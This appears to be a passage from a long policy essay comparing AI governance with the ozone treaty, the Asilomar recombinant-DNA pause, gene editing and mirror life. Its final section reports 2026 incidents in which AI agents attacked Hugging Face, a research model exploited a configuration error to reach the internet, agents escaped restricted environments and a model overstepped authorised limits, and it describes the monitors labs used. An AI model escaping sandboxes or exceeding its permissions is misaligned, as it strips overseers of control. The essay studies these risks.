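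The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is commercial. Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons programme but kept its nuclear power stations, which inspectors could distinguish from a weapons programme. No Swedish company lost customers, because there were no buyers for Swedish bombs. In AI, customers often pay for the same models that worry people, and their payments also fund the work that maintains the developers' skills.

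## The replacement of refrigerants that destroyed ozone

Unlike nuclear weapons, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had hundreds of millions of users. By the early 1970s these gases cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, pushed deodorant out of spray cans and made the bubbles in insulating foam. Earlier refrigerators had used ammonia or sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if a pipe leaked, whereas CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable. Rival governments nevertheless agreed to end almost all production of CFCs, and refrigerator manufacturers switched to other refrigerants.

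The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them reach the ozone layer intact. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that they circulate near the ground for decades without breaking down. In the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. It can repeat this with thousands of ozone molecules before something else binds it. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

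### From spray cans to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this damage in a 1974 paper in *Nature*. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and manufacturers called the idea speculative, but many Americans stopped buying aerosols. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. CFCs were easiest to replace in aerosols, because manufacturers could switch to a pump or a cheaper propellant. Replacing them in refrigeration and foam was harder, and growth in those uses soon caused world CFC production to rise again.

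In 1985 British scientists at the Halley research station reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring. Satellite records confirmed it. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA. Governments had signed a convention in Vienna two months before the Halley report, but it committed them only to cooperation and research.

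On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich members to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not settled what caused the ozone hole, and some blamed unusual winds. That month, research aircraft flew through the hole and found that ozone was lowest where a chlorine compound was most abundant. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010.

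### How the treaty works

The treaty limits both what a country produces and what it consumes, and it defines consumption as

production + imports − exports.

Under the treaty, a country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. Officials can check the amounts at factories and ports without inspecting homes.

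Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The ten actors in Butler's trap help show why this mattered. An actor that maintains its machines is better off by 2, whatever the others do. If each member of an agreement restricts trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.5, then four members are enough to cancel the gain from staying out, and with five an outsider does better to join. Each new member makes those still outside lose more, until all ten belong. The first five still have to commit together, and they must not lose much from the restrictions. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, is the usual example of a country that joined partly to protect its trade.

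Poorer countries received money as well as extra time. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

The fund depends on rich countries' willingness to keep paying. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and that the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, estimated it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million. Only $360 million of this is new money, according to the Ozone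 Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without asking every parliament to ratify the change. This helped them partly avoid Collingridge's dilemma, because they could start with modest cuts in 1987 and strengthen them as the evidence improved. They have always decided by consensus, although the Ozone Secretariat warned in a July 2026 report that a contested seat on the compliance committee might force the treaty's first vote.

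The exemptions made the limits easier to accept. Makers of asthma inhalers, for instance, could use CFCs until they had developed alternatives. A much larger exemption covers feedstocks, chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of feedstock production would escape into the air and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are well above what this assumption implies.

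### Refrigerators that still needed servicing

The treaty restricted the production of CFCs but let people keep using the equipment they owned. A household refrigerator is sealed and may never need more gas, but a car air conditioner leaks. Technicians could refill it with gas from stockpiles or scrapped machines, but repairs became more expensive as these supplies shrank. Most people eventually bought a replacement that used a different refrigerant. Governments had in effect used the need for maintenance to put pressure on owners, much as the United States did with China's chip factories, except that here the suppliers offered customers an alternative.

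Recovered refrigerant rarely covers all the demand. Suppose a million car air conditioners each lose 100 grams a year and need 100 tonnes in total to refill. If owners scrap a tenth of the cars each year and technicians recover 500 grams from each, that provides 50 tonnes. The other 50 tonnes must come from stockpiles, new production or smugglers.

Smugglers supplied a good deal of CFC refrigerant in the 1990s. CFCs were still legal to make in Russia, China and India, while the United States taxed them heavily and then ended most production. Importers disguised new gas as recycled gas, which the limits did not cover. Customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. Certifying technicians and prosecuting smugglers helped, but closing the factories probably mattered more. Russia shut its CFC factories at the end of 2000, with money from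 other governments.

When members later restricted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder substitutes that also damage ozone, they allowed small quantities for servicing after the main deadlines. Illegal trade still continues. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* describes illegal and mislabelled refrigerants across Africa that endanger technicians. African governments proposed measures against this trade in November 2026, but members could not agree on any.

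Old equipment also remains a source of emissions for decades. Vietnam had about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and newer refrigerants in its equipment in 2024, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The amount in discarded equipment is projected to rise from 560 tonnes a year to about 2,059 by 2050, and the country has few facilities to collect it.

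### What the treaty has achieved

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, but those already in the air disappear slowly. Since about 2000, their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen roughly a third of the way back to where they stood before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

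The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NASA now puts the Antarctic date later, in the 2070s, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay global recovery by up to a decade. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

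The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest on record by area. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and notes that ozone levels inside it stayed above those of the worst years.

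Under the treaty, many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members extended the treaty to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The members have so far had to redirect cooling technology twice, nearly thirty years apart.

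### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

In May 2018 the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration in the air of CFC-11, a gas used mostly in foam, was falling about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year to explain the slowdown, although countries were reporting almost no production. The increase was too large and sudden to have come from old foam, which leaks CFC-11 when builders demolish a house. The pattern of measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

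EIA investigators then approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and people at 18 companies admitted using the gas. It was cheaper than the legal alternative and, some said, made better foam.

In 2019 another team, led by Matthew Rigby, located much of the source. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The scientists used weather models to trace where the air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the readings. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

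China inspected foam companies, seized illegal gas and closed some production sites. By 2019 its emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level, and global emissions had dropped sharply. Axios' *UN report* (2023) says this put the ozone layer's recovery back on course.

Scientists had caught a violation inside a powerful country without entering it, which nuclear inspectors can seldom do. But they took about six years from the start of the increase, and they were lucky that two stations were downwind. The same method now detects more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries report. In November 2026 the members responded by encouraging countries to share their data voluntarily, but failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

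### Why it worked

In 1987 nobody sold a good substitute for the refrigerants in most refrigerators, although the availability of substitutes is the most familiar explanation for the replacement. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer, had found promising chemicals in the 1970s but cut back its research around 1980, when it no longer expected regulation. It resumed the work once limits looked likely. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty, but chemists already had good reason to think they could make them.

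Replacing CFCs was easier because a couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it could hope to sell the more expensive replacements to the same customers. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them and leave their foreign competitors alone, so they preferred an international limit. But DuPont opposed a complete ban until March 1988, when a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica. That opposition is evidence against some critics' view that the treaty succeeded because it suited DuPont.

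The size of the harm probably mattered more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto treaties, cites an American government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it around $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2075, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, the benefits would still have been well over $1 trillion. This matches the case in the ten-actor example where each actor's share of the harm exceeds its gain, so each would stop without any agreement.

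The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the treaty mostly wrote down cuts that countries were already willing to make. Their evidence fits the rich countries of the late 1980s, many of which cut further than the treaty required. It is less persuasive for China and India, where consumption was growing and which joined only after they were offered money, or for Russia, whose factories closed with outside help. The harm and the modest cost of avoiding it seem to have prompted the first cuts, and the treaty's trade rules and fund then brought in countries that would not otherwise have made them.

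### What AI has in common with CFCs

AI also depends on a handful of companies that make advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. Governments could limit these companies' production and refuse to trade with countries that stayed out of the agreement. China's response to the existing chip controls suggests that a large excluded country would try to build its own supply. This was a smaller worry with CFCs because they offered no military advantage.

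The most important difference between AI and these refrigerants is that AI has no substitute. A shopkeeper who wants cold milk doesn't care which gas cools it, but a company that pays for a highly capable model wants the capability itself, which is also what worries people. Substitution could work for narrower purposes. For example, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes might serve a drug company about as well as a general one that could also write malicious software. Customers whose work keeps changing would be much harder to satisfy with specialised models.

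AI companies also have less to gain from a switch than DuPont had, since many of them depend on the product that a treaty would restrict. People disagree about how likely the worst harms are, and they have nothing like the yearly map of the ozone hole to narrow the dispute. Governments that doubt the danger, or expect to gain more from AI than they lose, would need much stronger incentives than the Multilateral Fund provided.

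The need for servicing would give an AI treaty some leverage, but it would take effect slowly. Existing chips would keep working after a limit on new ones began, much as stockpiled refrigerant kept old air conditioners running. Unlike the refrigerant, which leaked away, the models would remain intact in the meantime.

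## Biologists who paused their own research

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Their request had no legal force, unlike the laws governments used to end CFC production. A profession has real control over work that only its members can do if they can all keep a promise not to do it.

### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread, and he gave up the plan.

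Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed an easier method that used plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Other laboratories soon asked Cohen for his plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of these laboratories wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. Berg's restraint had made little difference, much as Heisenberg would have predicted.

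Berg gathered a small committee in April 1974, and its letter appeared in *Science* that July. The signatories asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. They asked only for caution in work with ordinary animal DNA. They admitted that nobody had shown any of this to be dangerous, and that their request would delay some worthwhile research.

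Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation was discovered. The pause was also short and allowed most genetic research to continue, and the signatories had promised a conference to decide what should happen next.

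### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume behind suitable barriers, but that a few experiments were too risky for any existing laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) presents their conclusions.

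The scientists sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and matched each level to a set of barriers. Physical barriers ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological barriers were bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into guidelines with four physical levels, P1 to P4. For one class of experiments, the guidelines required that no more than one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

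NIH made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its grants, and following them was inconvenient. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a P4 laboratory it could use. Its rival Genentech, which Boyer had helped found in 1976, synthesized the gene chemically, a method the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded first. Companies also had no NIH grants to lose, although several promised to follow the guidelines.

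Researchers generally followed the guidelines, but not always. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

By then the risks looked smaller. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the mice rarely became infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines starting in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

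### Who was left out, and whether anyone was restrained

The organisers invited some lawyers and journalists, but most of the people at Asilomar were scientists who wanted to use the method. Laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had no say. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to *spineless again*, a post on Biosafety Now's campaign blog, the biologist and historian Matthew Cobb considers this one of the most significant omissions. He has a good case, because the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar at about the time it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that later used genetic engineering to develop weapons.

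In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents studied the subject for several months, and in February 1977 the council let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The residents and the council had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from outsiders than they thought.

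The historian Susan Wright and other critics argue that Asilomar was mainly a way to avoid regulation. By treating the hazard as a technical matter of containment, the scientists made themselves the obvious people to judge it. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, scientists lobbied against them, and none became law. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's broader significance as still controversial.

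The best reply is that the pause produced rules that researchers had to follow. The Harvard team is unlikely to have gone to Porton Down just for appearances, and a statute might have been much harder to relax than those rules once the evidence improved. Similarly, in 2012, influenza researchers stopped work on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals, first for 60 days and then for about a year. American policies on such research followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

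The critics have a stronger case about who held authority than about whether anyone held back. Biologists delayed some experiments by months or years and changed how they did others. But nobody at Asilomar had proposed giving up recombinant DNA, and the technology became an industry.

### Heritable genome editing

If scientists edit an embryo's DNA, the resulting child could pass the change on to its own children. CRISPR, a tool that researchers adapted for gene editing in 2012, made such editing cheap and fairly easy. In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another of the Asilomar organisers, joined Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and others in strongly discouraging its use to create gene-edited babies.

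An international summit that December called clinical use irresponsible until it was safe and had broad social support, but appointed no one to decide when those conditions were met. In 2017 the US National Academies weakened the norm somewhat by concluding that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so editing exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019. Several American scientists had known about the experiment. Some urged him to stop, but none made it public.

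Almost all of He Jiankui's colleagues condemned him for implanting edited embryos, but only the state could punish him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime from 2021.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. Each government would promise not to allow such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Governments never adopted the proposal, partly because other leading scientists, including Jennifer Doudna, preferred strict regulation. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

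Investors, however, had begun to fund research on editing embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million for it in 2025. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar aims. Preventive says it will not start a pregnancy until research shows that the method is safe. American law prevents regulators from considering an application to do so, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had looked at basing itself in the United Arab Emirates.

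### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of them. DNA is built from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules by shape and often cannot act on the mirror versions, which makes those versions useful to drugmakers. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

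In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest research for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, according to the MIT Technology Review article *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria. The 38 authors included people who had hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had started out sceptical of the danger. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

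They argued that a mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as ordinary *E. coli* can. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could enter bodies through the small breaks in skin and gut that regularly let in other bacteria. The immune system might barely respond, so the bacterium could multiply until it killed its host. They could not rule out that it would spread across many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

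Adamala and colleagues also considered the kind of biological barrier that had let research resume after Asilomar. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but once the bacterium existed, someone else could remove that dependence fairly easily. Adamala's group therefore recommended against building mirror bacteria unless strong evidence of safety emerged, whereas Berg's group had wanted to wait only until the work could be done safely.

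Much of this is extrapolation, and nobody can test the claims about the worst harms without making a mirror bacterium. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, as saying "we should not restrict research too early". His worry applies more to research on mirror molecules, which Adamala and colleagues do not want to restrict. They see few benefits in mirror bacteria, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

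It is much harder to agree on where forbidden research begins. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins. A mirror ribosome might produce mirror-image drugs cheaply, but it would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists consider creating a mirror ribosome a red line, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). In 2022, Ting Zhu's laboratory in China made a mirror enzyme that can produce the mirror ribosome's RNA.

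Work on ordinary synthetic cells, which the warning encouraged, also brings mirror bacteria closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, assembled a cell-like system that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Anyone who can build a whole bacterium from non-living parts could in principle repeat the process with mirror parts.

### From a warning to a funding ban

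Nearly a hundred experts met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss mirror life. The scientists and ethicists there concluded that nobody should create it, according to the Institut Pasteur, which hosted the meeting. Many of them thought self-regulation would not be enough, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Adamala says in the same report that virtually everyone in the small field has agreed not to build mirror cells. Meetings followed in Manchester and at the US National Academies that September.

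Opinion outside the field was less settled. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* reports that organisers of an American policy meeting polled 125 biosafety officers, scientists, congressional staff and others, and found them notably uncertain about how risky mirror life would be.

Official bodies nevertheless moved quickly. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible, and a UNESCO committee has asked for a global moratorium. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror life.

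The strongest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and names the creation of mirror organisms as an example. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees.

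The policy has large gaps, and no binding global ban exists. The policy does not stop privately funded work, though institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report any such research funded by others. It also does not name mirror ribosomes, so a laboratory wanting to build one might face only an outside review.

### What made the norms hold or fail

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing, 2015 | Mirror life, 2024 |
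|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from profitable use | Insulin on sale eight years later | Companies raised money ten years later but had no approved product | At least a decade from being possible, with few expected benefits |
| People able to do the work | Probably hundreds | Probably thousands | Nobody yet, and few were trying |
| Enforcement by funders | NIH grant conditions from 1976 | NIH refused to pay, but He found other money | US federal ban from 2026 |

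The number of people able to do the forbidden work matters because a single defector can break a norm against ever doing it. Suppose *N* people could do the work and each independently has a chance *p* of doing it in any year. The norm then survives *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). If *p* is one in a thousand, 20 people have an 82% chance of keeping the norm for a decade, while a thousand people have only a 37% chance of keeping it for one year.

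If funders and employers cut each person's yearly chance of breaking the norm to one in ten thousand, the thousand people have a 90% chance of getting through a year without a breach, but only a 37% chance of getting through a decade. This calculation assumes that people act independently, although colleagues can talk each other out of things. It still helps explain how He could break a norm that nearly everybody in his field accepted. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision, so neither his funders nor his colleagues were in a position to stop him.

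The prospect of profit gradually makes research harder to give up. The 1975 *Summary Statement* reported no practical application of recombinant DNA yet, but predicted many. Genentech was founded within 15 months, and a permanent ban would have become more expensive every year. Mirror bacteria are the easiest of the three to give up because hardly anyone expects to earn money from them. If a mirror ribosome turned out to make valuable drugs, the researchers' agreement would be seriously tested for the first time.

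### How AI researchers have used the example

AI researchers have met at Asilomar twice, seeking the authority of the biologists' meeting there. A panel of the main American association for AI met there in 2009, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference there that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Neither group named any research that its members would stop, although doing so was the purpose of Berg's letter.

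The same institute came closer in March 2023, with an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. To show that this was possible, the letter cited society's earlier pauses on technologies such as human germline modification (heritable editing). Thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no major laboratory paused.

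Berg had dropped his own experiment before he asked others to wait. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter in the same month that he set up a new AI company, xAI. Most signatories did not train such models, so they could not have stopped the work themselves. The people who trained the models mostly worked for companies that sold them, whereas the biologists of 1974 had university posts and could turn to other experiments without losing their salaries.

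## Attempts to slow artificial intelligence in 2026

No major AI laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. Most of these pauses lasted a few weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Governments opened talks and signed a voluntary accord with the industry, but none is known to have ordered a laboratory to stop developing a model.

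### What the companies stopped

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its commitment to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic reasoned that pausing alone could leave the world less safe if other developers carried on, which is the same problem faced by an actor who stops alone in Butler's trap.

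In June Anthropic said it could support a pause if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reports. The laboratories would need agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, a body with the authority to call a halt, and a way to confirm that their rivals had stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that none of this existed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

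OpenAI had more immediate reasons to pause development. In July, during a test of hacking skills, a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's rules committed it to pausing development at that level, and Fortune (2026) describes the pause that followed as the company's first over safety.

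The pauses affected different stages of training. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied from run to run | OpenAI cleared each kind of work separately |
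| OpenAI, August | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs and a ban on internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Still in force in early December |

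Anthropic also reported in August that it had suspended its riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pauses and describes the new monitoring. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This may slow research more in the long run than a two-week pause, because the cost is ongoing.

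The new safeguards did not prevent the September incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

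The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Shelving a release slows development less than pausing training does, since the company can still use the model for its own research.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the clearest case of a company slowing down without an accident forcing it to. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and stronger evidence that the model would behave as intended. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), six weeks is very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the closest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half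 of Anthropic's lead.

The delay doesn't cover smaller research projects, which continue and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by January. This condition is stricter than a fixed date, but Anthropic itself will judge whether its security has improved enough.

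### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the general case for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

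He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026 newer models were good subjects for study, and he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He still did not want to halt training or technical progress.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

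Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning about a commercial race but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially if guided by the company that was winning. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and it raised $81.3 billion in November, eleven days before announcing its delay.

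Investors who hope for fast growth might not welcome a delay, so the share sale doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. But the sale makes Karpf's question more pressing, because Anthropic now answers to shareholders who could lose money each time it waits. Amodei has since asked for legislation himself. A law that bound every company would also remove some of the disadvantage of waiting.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for such a law: risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to pace the frontier. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or release of a model above certain capability thresholds if its safeguards were inadequate. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, intended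 to stop a model from immediately building its successor without people.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

A waiting period slows progress more as development gets faster. If each new model takes 90 days to build and depends on help from the previous one, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which slows progress only slightly. If AI shortens the work to 10 days, a company could build 36 models a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. In practice, staff could keep working with the older model during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

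OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

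OpenAI would set these thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it would make a poor legal limit by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

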